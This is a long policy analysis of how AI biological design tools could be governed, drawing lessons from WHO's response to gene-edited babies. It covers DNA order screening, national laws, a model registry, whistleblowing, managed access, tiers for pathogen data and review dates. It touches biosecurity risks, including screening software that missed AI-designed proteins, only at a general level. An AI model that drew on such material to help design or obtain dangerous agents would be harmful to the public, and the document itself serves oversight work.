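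DNA synthesis screening is the most developed control. Companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. Large suppliers began doing this voluntarily in the late 2000s, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical standard in 2024. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without publicising it.

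Screening software also needs regular updates. In October 2025, a study in *Science* found that the software had not kept up with AI protein design, though the researchers did not show that the designs would be harmful. The screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared.

| Place | Rules on DNA orders | Rules on AI biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, fully in force from October 2027 | No federal rule on building or releasing them |
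| European Union | A proposed law would make every supplier screen | The AI Act covers general-purpose models, and Halstead judged that most biological tools fall outside it |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | None when Halstead reviewed the law; a government institute studies the risks |
| China | No national guidance, though the largest suppliers follow an industry code | A 2021 biosecurity law regulates risky biotechnology research in general |

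The newest policy is the American one, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline President Trump had set. Suppliers that want certification must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

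The policy is enforced through federal funding, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity in Washington, adds that a later president can revise the policy and that NIST's role depends on its budget. The charity wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier. Neither bill had passed when it wrote on 12 November.

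American rules on the design tools themselves have loosened. A 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than a set amount of computing power, but Trump withdrew it in 2025. A California law passed that year requires safety frameworks only from developers of models trained with far more computing power than ESM3 or Evo 2 needed. In July 2026 the White House ended federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy still permits purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". A group of officials will monitor the field.

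The EU may soon have the strictest rules on DNA. The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. According to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, an advisory group would watch for new risks, including those from AI models in biology. The proposal was still in negotiation in October 2026, when a committee of Austria's upper house discussed it. All the parties there welcomed its aims, but one senator cited a warning from the Austrian states about giving the Commission ever more power (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026). Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

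### What the two problems share

Genome editing and AI biological design tools both became cheap and spread quickly. CRISPR simplified genome editing, and design tools replace some of the trial and error that used to take an expert months. According to Halstead, the price of made-to-order genes fell a thousandfold between 2000 and 2016. Practical skill is still scarce in both fields. Making an edited child requires an embryologist, and turning a designed sequence into a working organism requires a good laboratory and usually many attempts.

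Genome editing and AI biological design tools could both greatly benefit patients, which makes a general ban on either unattractive. An approved treatment for sickle cell disease uses genome editing, and design tools already contribute to vaccines and cancer therapies. Each field now also contributes to the other, as Origin's work shows. Regulators could forbid heritable editing, which has little benefit, and still allow somatic editing, which has most of it. Design tools are harder to divide this way, because the same model may help both a vaccine laboratory and someone planning an attack.

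Both gene editing and AI biological design cross borders. WHO's committee worried about researchers who move to countries with weak rules, and Halstead worries that developers of biological tools would do the same. DNA suppliers are even more international. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that China has about 34% of them and that its AI developers publish more of their models. It recommends putting DNA screening on the agenda of talks between the US and Chinese governments.

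American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so suppliers anywhere have a reason to meet American rules. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a law covering the whole American market could affect roughly half of global orders. BGI and Tsingke, two large Chinese suppliers, already belong to the industry's screening consortium. WHO lacked this advantage in responding to gene-edited babies, because there was no comparable export market through which one country could discipline foreign fertility clinics. Still, Congress has not passed the law that the estimate assumes, and even that law would leave a large gap of about half of global orders.

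Private money weakens oversight in both fields. He Jiankui funded his trial largely outside the normal grant system, and investors fund the embryo-editing start-ups of 2026. Rules attached to public grants, whether for embryos or DNA, don't cover such privately funded work. Competition makes this worse, because a DNA supplier that skips the checks can sell faster and more cheaply, and a clinic in a permissive country can offer what careful clinics refuse.

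### A clinical act and a file

For each gene-edited baby, a doctor has to transfer an embryo to a woman, and the authorities can stop the procedures at a clinic by closing it. But when developers release an AI model with open weights, meaning they publish its trained parameters, anyone can copy, run or alter it. The developers cannot take it back, even if they later discover a danger they had missed.

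The American policy of July 2026 nevertheless draws a line similar to the one between germline and heritable editing. Many countries let scientists edit embryos in a dish but not start a pregnancy with them. The American policy lets federally funded scientists design biological agents on a computer, but its restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous one. Both rules apply at a physical step, but an edited embryo stays in a freezer, while a design can reach a laboratory on another continent in seconds.

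### Where someone could intervene

The hospital and ethics committees that He Jiankui deceived or avoided had a duty to stop him. Much of the work on AI biological design tools does not go before any such body, because ethics committees protect research participants, and training a model on public protein data involves none.

The places to intervene are therefore the training data, the model weights and the suppliers of DNA. Developers could control the weights through managed access, giving a model only to users they have checked. Zakaria and colleagues note recent calls to do this for the most capable tools. Managed access would go against the field's habit of sharing nearly everything, and dozens of competing research groups would all have to comply, since a single comparable open model would defeat the purpose.

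DNA suppliers most resemble fertility clinics, because a design has to be made into physical material before it can hurt anyone. Mehta and Hopkins call DNA synthesis the key chokepoint. But a supplier knows less than a clinic does. A fertility doctor knows that the patient wants a baby, while a supplier sees a sequence and a customer's name among a great many harmless orders and has to guess the purpose. Most governments license fertility clinics or regulate medicine in some way, but few regulate the sale of DNA.

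### Who would break the rules

He Jiankui wanted recognition, and his efforts to get it exposed him. Someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would avoid attention. Journals, funders and scientific societies have nothing to withhold from such a person, so the softer tools in WHO's framework would be much less effective.

Halstead also expects well-meaning scientists to publish papers that draw attention to dangerous findings from these tools, because their field rewards openness. These scientists are much more like He Jiankui than the hidden attacker is, since they want to publish and care about their standing, although their motives are better than his. Editors, funders and colleagues could influence them, probably more easily than they influenced him, because most would not want to cross a line if somebody pointed it out. Soft law is worth having for this group, but the hidden attacker calls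 for checks that work on people who do not care about their reputations, such as screening DNA orders.

### The missing line

WHO could start from existing agreement, because most of the countries surveyed in 2020 already prohibited heritable editing and everyone could recognise the prohibited act.

States have an even firmer agreement against biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has more than 180 member states but no inspectorate. It forbids weapons, which a protein design model is not. There is also no agreed threshold at which a tool becomes too capable to publish.

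The 2023 US executive order on AI tried to set a threshold based on the computing power used in training. Halstead found only three known models that appeared to exceed it. He doubted that computing power was a good guide to risk, because biological tools vary so much that a small specialised one could be riskier than a large general one. Zakaria and colleagues want separate treatment for models that predict protein shapes, those that write new sequences and those that design genomes. Even DNA suppliers, who have worked on this the longest, use different lists of sequences of concern, and NIST now has to write a common list for the United States.

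A company developing a vaccine and an attacker might both ask how a virus could change to escape the vaccine. Lu and Lewis list this overlap among the obstacles to building refusals into models. There is no similar ambiguity about purpose when an edited embryo is placed in a woman's uterus.

### Who would be harmed

He Jiankui's experiment put three identifiable children at risk, and a court could connect what happened to them with particular defendants. The children's descendants might inherit the changes, but the changes would spread slowly and to few people. A harmful pathogen could affect millions of people who never came near the person responsible.

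The cause of an outbreak might also remain in dispute. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later found that the victims had been in a line downwind of a military plant. American politicians were still arguing in 2026 about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Deterrence may have worked after He Jiankui went to prison, but it is weaker here because a regulator who cannot establish what happened will struggle to punish anyone.

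Oversight that stopped most illegal embryo editing would be a considerable success, since each case it missed would harm a few people. ChinaTalk argues that biosecurity can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent person finds the gap. This is true of the worst case, but how likely that case is remains a separate question, and turning a design into an epidemic would still take many practical steps.

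Regulators also have less time to correct a mistake with AI biological design tools. WHO advised regulators eight months after the news of the twins, and no known pregnancy resulted from the delay. It declared COVID-19 a pandemic 71 days after the first cluster of cases was reported.

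## Copying the WHO instruments for AI biological design: the arguments

To govern AI biological design tools, a government or international body could copy five instruments from the WHO response to gene-edited babies: an expert committee that speaks early, a registry, a reporting channel, conditions on licences, funding and publication, and a fixed review date. Hardly anyone has argued in print for or against copying them. The published comparisons of genome editing with AI mostly concern AI in general, so anyone judging each instrument has to infer much of the argument from how it performed in genome editing.

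### Who has made the comparison

Two people who took part in the events of 2018 have come closest to making this argument: David Baltimore, who chaired the committee behind the Hong Kong summit, and Robin Lovell-Badge, who sat on WHO's Committee. *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, their chapter in a University of Pennsylvania volume on AI in science, reviews the statements from the 2015, 2018 and 2023 summits. Despite their own involvement, they concede that the first statement failed to stop He Jiankui. They know of no later attempt at heritable editing but are "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". They still think leading scientists should propose principles for the use of AI in research now, although "more stringent governance may be necessary" later.

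Vermeer's report for the research organisation RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks the genetic engineering model may suit AI that is cheap to develop but very dangerous, which describes the riskier biological design tools fairly well. His best example is the 1970s pause on combining DNA from different organisms, which laboratories everywhere observed until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in 1975. That pause involved few researchers and technical questions, whereas heritable editing involved more people, more money and ethical disputes that nobody could settle. He counts the 2018 gene-editing case as a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about it and did not stop it.

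Vermeer also lists differences between genetic engineering and AI, but some of them matter less for AI used in biology. He treats genetic engineering as having no military use only because he deliberately excludes biological weapons from the comparison. He found no consensus on the risks of AI in 2024, but by June 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies had publicly agreed that their technology could make biological weapons easier to obtain. The remaining difference is that existing rules can track the cell cultures and patients that genetic engineers work with, while an AI model is a file, which is harder to track.

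Piers Millett was the lead writer for WHO's Committee and later ran the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which helps DNA suppliers screen orders. In *Engineering biology* (2024), a transcript of evidence to an inquiry by the UK House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, he describes AI in biology as a field that "sits ahead of regulation", where governments have to encourage good behaviour and learn from it what the rules should be. He thinks governments have a much better chance of stopping a malicious person when a digital design becomes physical DNA, so he wants screening strengthened first. He does not offer the WHO Framework as a template. Metzl, a former member of the WHO Committee, writes that AI and synthetic biology raise the same governance questions as genome editing, but he does not say which of the Committee's answers would carry over.

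### A committee that speaks early

The case for an early statement is that officials who face a new proposal need something to cite and cannot wait two years for a full report. WHO's Committee declared heritable editing irresponsible at its first meeting, 114 days after the news of the twins, and the Russian health ministry later cited WHO's position.

The Committee could work quickly because it started from an existing agreement, and there is none on design tools. In May 2024 INHR, a Geneva-based organisation that runs unofficial talks between American, Chinese and other experts, convened a group on AI and biology. The group had no official mandate and was not responding to a scandal, and it published *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) 19 months later. The recommendations have unusual backing, including a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory, St Petersburg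 State University and an American university centre. But on the hardest question, the group asks governments only to consider "under what circumstances" they might limit access to a model, which sets no limit that a developer could break.

A narrower statement might be possible, since Vermeer's history suggests that scientists agree more easily on a technical safety question than on a broad ethical one. They have begun to agree on biological data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that more than 100 researchers at a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping to make weapons. A new committee could build on this by declaring that nobody should openly release a model trained on the most dangerous pathogen data until independent reviewers have examined it. Nobody has proposed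 exactly this statement, but an editor or a funder could check whether a developer had complied with it. The statement should also include the conditions for ending the restriction, which WHO's advice of July 2019 did not.

The other lesson of the WHO timeline is that the long report was slow, appearing 31 months after the news broke. Millett recommended deadlines of about six months, like the 180-day limits in the 2023 US executive order on AI. Deadlines help when somebody in authority still wants the work done. The White House met one of the 180-day limits, publishing its framework for DNA screening the day before Millett gave evidence. A later president set a deadline for revising that framework, but the new policy appeared 15 months late.

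### A registry of models

*Without Global Governance, AI-Enabled Biodesign Tools Risk Dangerous Proliferation*, a position paper for the 2025 AI conference NeurIPS, proposes an international registry that would classify models by risk. Only vetted users would have access to the most capable models, and a reserve would give all countries fair access in a health emergency. The paper argues that screening DNA against lists of known pathogens will not catch new designs, so governments should control the tools as they control exports with military uses. This registry would do far more than the WHO's, which does not grant permission for anything.

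A list would be useful even without those powers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who surveyed 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. They had to find the tools themselves. An official who learned of a dangerous weakness shared by several models would also have to find those models before she could warn anyone.

RAND is building the nearest thing to a registry. With the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, it rated 57 leading tools and marked 13 of them red, for high concern, and 15 amber. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes the plan to turn this one-off survey into a continuous service. Software will search the web for new tools, a language model will sort them by their technical descriptions, and experts will review the important ones. The safety report seems to draw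 on the same survey, since it gives the same proportion of high-risk tools, 23%. It adds that 61.5% of these, which would be eight of the 13, were fully open source.

Like WHO's Registry, RAND's design collects what developers have already published and requires nothing from them. It will therefore probably miss tools whose descriptions lack the expected words, as WHO's filter missed about a fifth of the known trials. RAND's design does include expert reviewers, which the Committee wanted for WHO's Registry but WHO does not appear to have supplied.

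Unlike a list of clinical trials, a list of dangerous models could also help an attacker find them. RAND's answer is to publish summaries and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted governments. This is sensible, but outsiders then cannot check the ratings, and outside checking was much of the point of registering trials. A reasonable compromise would be to publish that a model exists, who is responsible for it and whether anyone has reviewed it, but withhold what the reviewers found it could do.

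#### Drafting an entry

No registry yet collects the fields below. They combine WHO's standard trial record with the *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a catalogue of biological models that already records whether developers check users' identity and publish their weights and code. Suppose a university laboratory has built a model called Aldine, which proposes new enzymes for recycling plastic, and wants to let anyone download it.

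| Field | What the laboratory would enter | The failure in trial records to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Aldine 1.0, with a permanent number | The same trial appeared in several registries |
| Type of tool | Protein design, chosen from a fixed list | Keyword searches missed some trials and returned irrelevant ones |
| Responsible person | The head of the laboratory and a lasting contact address | 25 of 81 records named no investigator |
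| Training data | Public protein sequences, with those of viruses removed | 33 records did not identify the editing tool |
| Access | Weights and code open to all | Most records left out how the editor would reach the cells |
| Independent review | Reviewer, date and reference number | Only 13 records gave an ethics approval |
| Risk rating | To be completed by the registry's reviewers | Clinics used an entry as a sign of approval |
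| Dates | Registered eight weeks before release | Sponsors registered almost a third of trials late |
| Tests and incidents | A summary within a year, then updates | Few trials posted results |
| Parent and later versions | Models it builds on, and known copies | Trials have no equivalent |

Most of these fields would cost the laboratory an afternoon. Four of them show where the copy would fit badly.

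Laboratories would usually have no reviewer to name in the review field, because no committee has the job of reviewing protein models. That is still informative if the form requires an answer, but many trial registries did not require one. If a laboratory did name a reviewer, the registry's staff should write to that reviewer to confirm the review, because He Jiankui's team had a fake review certificate.

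The risk rating is harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, rates a tool by its capability, who can use it and how bad the consequences of misuse would be. On that scale, protein design is a moderate risk by itself and a higher one when the user also has access to DNA synthesis or an automated laboratory. Aldine's rating could therefore change even if Aldine did not. RAND uses colours and other specialists use numbered levels. A registry that accepted all of these scales would be unreadable, so it would have to choose one before it opened. The laboratory should not assign the rating itself, because a careless developer could use a self-awarded "low" to look legitimate, as the stem cell clinics did with their registry numbers.

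The date of registration matters more for an AI model than for a clinical trial. If a sponsor registers a trial late, a regulator can still stop it, which limits the harm to patients already treated. Nobody can recall a model after release, so an entry made a week later could only record the release.

There is no good way to handle the last field. Anyone who downloads Aldine can train it further, rename it and publish the result, and the registry entry would describe only the laboratory's version. Websites that host models could ask for a registry number with each upload and use it to link the copies to the entry, but this would work only when uploaders answer honestly.

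#### Why anyone would register

Researchers register clinical trials largely because leading journals have refused to publish unregistered ones since 2005. Axios' *Pressure mounts to keep tabs on powerful biotechnologies* reported in 2021 that WHO's advisers wanted journals and funders to put the same pressure on genome editing researchers. Journals would have less power over AI models, because developers often post a model online with a draft paper months before any editor sees it. A journal would have to require registration before release and be prepared to reject good work that broke the rule. Conferences, funders and hosting sites would have to require registration too. A company that never publishes would escape, though the risk is lower if it also keeps its model on its own computers.

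The registry would also need a rule for which models to include. Computing power is a poor criterion, for the reasons Halstead gave, but the type of training data could serve instead. Developers know what data they used, and a rule that covered only models trained on sensitive pathogen data would exempt most of the field, including Aldine. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, sets out a gentler start, in which governments assess the risks from published literature and write voluntary guidelines with industry before they require anything.

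### A reporting channel

Someone might want to report a person, such as a colleague who seems to be planning something dangerous, or a weakness, such as a model that turns out to do something its makers never intended. WHO's proposed channel dealt only with people's conduct.

In software, whoever finds a flaw customarily tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Millett warned the Lords that biologists cannot simply borrow this custom, and that regulators and companies would have to agree who tells whom and when a finding becomes public. He did not see much of that happening in 2024. The custom has since worked at least once, when screening companies repaired their software before *Science* published a study of its weaknesses in October 2025. Those companies still controlled their software, whereas the makers of an open model cannot repair copies that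 others have downloaded.

The law offers more to people who report misconduct, but it was written with large companies in mind. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects staff who handle safety risks and warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, but its computing-power threshold excludes the makers of biological tools such as Evo 2. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. That protection can cover university staff, but only if there is a breach to report, and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A bipartisan group of US senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety. It has no computing-power threshold, so it comes closest to covering a biology laboratory.

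A junior researcher who thinks her laboratory is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model would probably have no protection under California's AI law. In Europe she might be protected but have no breach to report. Her university's misconduct office would be puzzled by her report, because her field rewards publishing models openly. She is in much the same position as He Jiankui's foreign confidants, who had strong suspicions but no rule to cite and nowhere to report them.

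These laws also address a different problem from the one the Committee raised. They protect insiders from their employers, but most of the people He Jiankui confided in were outsiders who needed somewhere to report.

Britain has a small working example of such a place in the Biosecurity Leadership Council, which brings scientists and officials together. Until recently, Millett explained, a worried scientist could use an anonymous police tip line, but few would call the police because a researcher elsewhere was "asking awkward questions". The Council gave them somebody to talk to informally. He contrasted it with an American programme that relies on the FBI, which he thought would not suit a country of Britain's size. The informal approach makes it easier to raise a concern for people who know a member of the Council, but it does little for a student in another country, where a report may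 well originate.

INHR's group recommended that each government name one office as its technical contact on AI and biology. The group meant this for conversations between governments, but the same office could publish an address and accept reports from anyone. This would take much less work than the WHO channel, which needed a worldwide collaboration and was not created. A government could still ignore the reports it receives, or be the subject of one. Involving the police would be more appropriate than it seemed to the American experts who designed a channel for genome editing, because making a biological weapon, unlike most research misconduct, is a crime almost everywhere.

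### Conditions on access, money and publication

The Broad Institute forbade heritable editing in one sentence of its patent licence. A model's developers can write a similar sentence into the terms of use, and many do. If the weights are open, though, the developers have to trust strangers to obey it. Most recent proposals therefore focus on who gets the model.

#### Checking the user

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sort tools into four levels of risk. They would let developers release only the lowest level openly. For the rest, the checks become stricter as the risk rises. They are lighter for people who use the model through an API, where it runs on the developer's computers and the developer can watch for misuse and keep the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind already does something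 like this with AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use it online, and academics can apply to download the weights.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three tiers of checks modelled on the rules that make banks verify their customers. They argue that filters on a model's answers are unreliable in biology because nobody can predict well enough what a new sequence will do, but developers can at least find out who is using the model.

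Checks on people can fail. He Jiankui's team got past a hospital's blood tests by using stand-ins. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, attribute the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, to a government microbiologist who worked with some of the world's deadliest pathogens. He would have passed any check of his credentials. This is a good argument for supervising how people use AI biological design tools as well as who gets access, and so for offering the tools through APIs rather than as downloads.

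The people who build these tools also have little reason to cooperate. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic at the University of Virginia who sits on promotion committees praises the Carter and Butchello plan but doubts that university laboratories will adopt it. Those committees took years to learn to value open software, and most would not count a restricted release as an achievement. The laboratory would also have to pay to run the service. Carter and Butchello partly address the cost by asking funders to provide cheap computing for developers who manage access properly. Journals could help with recognition. *Science* published the 2025 study of screening software although IBBIS and Microsoft released its sensitive data and tools only in tiers, and a promotion committee will count a paper in *Science* regardless of how the code was shared.

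Vermeer's history of encryption suggests a deeper objection. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition, but determined foreigners obtained it anyway, American companies lost sales, and the security agencies lost the industry's trust. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that relies heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. General AI systems make the problem worse. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that they may increasingly be able to reproduce part of what a restricted tool does. Managed access would then provide a delay and a record of who used what, which is useful but less than its supporters sometimes imply.

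#### Tiers for biological data

Bloomfield and colleagues would intervene earlier, by controlling access to the data that models learn from. They sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0, with no restrictions, would hold the vast majority of biological data. Level 4 would hold data showing how changes to viruses with pandemic potential make them more dangerous. Users would need an account at the lower levels and approval or screening at the upper ones. The most sensitive data would stay in secure computing environments, where researchers would run their programs and take away only checked results. Health researchers in England already study patients' records this way. In Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons*, Bloomfield compared the plan with the rules that protect people whose genetic data scientists use.

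There is early evidence for the idea. Both ESM3 and Evo 2 performed noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers withheld viral data. Bloomfield and colleagues say they assume that a model needs laboratory measurements, not just sequences, to learn the most worrying things. If large amounts of ordinary sequence data turn out to be enough, they would have to redraw the levels. Their proposal would also restrict only new data, because public data cannot be withdrawn.

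This partly answers Vermeer. Data can leak as easily as software, but someone first has to produce it in a laboratory, which takes money and skill. A government can attach conditions at that stage, before there is any data to copy.

Bloomfield and colleagues also draw several lessons from American research oversight that seem to match WHO's difficulties. They want rules that scientists can apply without guessing, enforced by a body that does not fund the research. The rules should bind everybody, not only scientists with federal grants. They also want decisions to have a guaranteed deadline and be open to appeal. They propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board. If Congress is slow, agencies such as the NIH could write a first version of the rules, as the NIH did for research on human subjects at its own hospital.

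A new epidemic would be the plan's hardest test. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the University of Virginia academic imagines the plan in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the virus's genome on 10 January, and vaccine developers were at work within weeks, using the kind of measurements that the upper levels would restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in early January a panel would have had to decide that the outbreak was serious before anybody knew its scale.

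Restrictions could instead lapse automatically for any virus already spreading among people, and a panel would have to meet to reimpose them. Neither side has proposed this. The trigger would have to be quick and public. A declaration of emergency would come too late, since WHO declared one on 30 January, 20 days after the genome appeared. WHO's first public notice of the outbreak, on 5 January, would have been early enough. The drawback is that data on a dangerous new virus would be open just when many people were studying it, but the virus itself would already be circulating.

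It is harder to predict how much restrictions would hinder ordinary research. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from an American engineering biology consortium, recommends keeping restrictions proportionate to the risk, because the same tools are used in work on vaccines, crops and precision medicine. Lu and Lewis propose that governments test models centrally against shared benchmarks, sparing each developer the expense, and then require developers to follow norms set by the scientific community. They also want the public to help decide the hard trade-offs.

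### A fixed review date

The WHO review is overdue, but setting a fixed review date may still be a sound idea, because this review was poorly set up. WHO's staff would have been judging their own work.

The scientists' summits did rather better without any formal duty. In 2015 the organisers wrote that scientists should revisit the question regularly, and they issued new statements in 2018 and 2023. Less than two years after WHO published its Framework, the 2023 committee, chaired by Lovell-Badge, said that governance frameworks for the responsible use of heritable editing "are not in place". Its statement is brief, but it is a public assessment of the state of governance. The organisers produced it because the conference was happening anyway and they had to issue a closing statement.

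British experience suggests another cheap solution. Millett did not know how the government would review its 2023 biosecurity strategy, and he hoped the wait would be shorter than the seven years he thought it had taken the first time. Sophie Rose, who gave evidence beside him, said that her think tank was already checking progress on each of the strategy's 15 outcomes for its first anniversary. An outside group can do this without permission when a government has published specific promises. Such a group would have struggled to do the same with WHO's recommendations, many of which had no deadline.

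Three years would be too long to wait for a review of design tools. Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, and 18 months later *Science* published the work on AI-designed bacteriophages. It would be more useful to review the published evidence every year, as Halstead recommends, and to let the reviewers call for new tests or rules when they find a new ability. Rose similarly argued for repeated measurement, so that a government can see a capability improving and act before it becomes dangerous.

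Some people would go further and have the rules themselves expire unless renewed, as the American ban on edited embryos does. An expiry date forces a decision, but it also lets a good rule lapse if a distracted legislature does nothing. A one-month lapse in the rules for models could allow a release that nobody can undo, so it would be safer to keep those rules in force and make the review compulsory.

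### Who should host them

Patrick and Barton describe the present arrangements for governing bioengineering as a "regime complex", meaning overlapping treaties, organisations and industry groups with nobody in charge. A body inside or outside that complex would have to host any of the instruments above.

| Possible host | What it could bring | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Experience with the Registry, contacts in health ministries, guidance on responsible research | Money, powers of enforcement and the United States as a member |
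| Biological Weapons Convention | A near-universal ban on the weapons themselves | Inspectors, staff and agreement among its members |
| A new international body | A mandate written for the purpose | A founder, a budget and anything physical to inspect |
| National regulators | Law, courts, funding and licences | Reach beyond their borders |

WHO has the most relevant experience but a discouraging record. In 2021 Axios quoted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, who accepted that WHO could not enforce standards for dangerous research but thought that scientists might hold one another to them. Setting such standards remains the best use of WHO. INHR's group, which has Chinese, Russian and American supporters, took its definitions of biosafety and biosecurity from WHO's guidance, so WHO can still supply definitions that rival countries will share. But as a health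 organisation, it is not equipped to judge military intentions or handle secret assessments of AI models.

The Biological Weapons Convention has the clearest legal claim. Patrick and Barton want to give it more staff, better monitoring and stronger means of investigating violations, and INHR's group would add a scientific process to advise members on AI. In 2024 Millett, who spent much of his career working on the Convention for the United Nations, expected substantive work there to be very difficult in the short to medium term, because some states did not want any multilateral process to succeed. Bringing design tools with peaceful uses into the treaty could also take years of argument over definitions.

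A new body would avoid those histories. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Vermeer thinks it would suit only AI that is expensive to build and depends on physical materials that inspectors can count. Biological design tools are mostly cheap, and inspectors cannot count model weights as they count physical materials. WHO's Committee, which had a narrower subject, considered permanent bodies and concluded that the world would not fund them.

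Anything that requires compulsion therefore falls to national regulators. Bloomfield and colleagues want a national Pathogen Data Board but acknowledge that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because open data crosses borders at once. Millett suggested using markets to encourage this. Britain, for example, could require companies selling engineered products there to show that their developers had screened their DNA orders, and the condition might later cover model registration. He also pointed to the ISO, whose standards large companies find hard to ignore, and to the Australia Group, some 50 states by his count, which coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials.

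The instruments could be divided among several institutions, and the WHO experience is an argument for doing so. Regulators with budgets could run the data rules and the reporting offices, linked by the national contacts that INHR's group proposed. A research organisation such as RAND could keep the registry if governments paid for it and another body reviewed it. WHO would keep only the task of announcing that a new disease is spreading, which no other body can do as well. Its announcement would be the regulators' signal to open the data.
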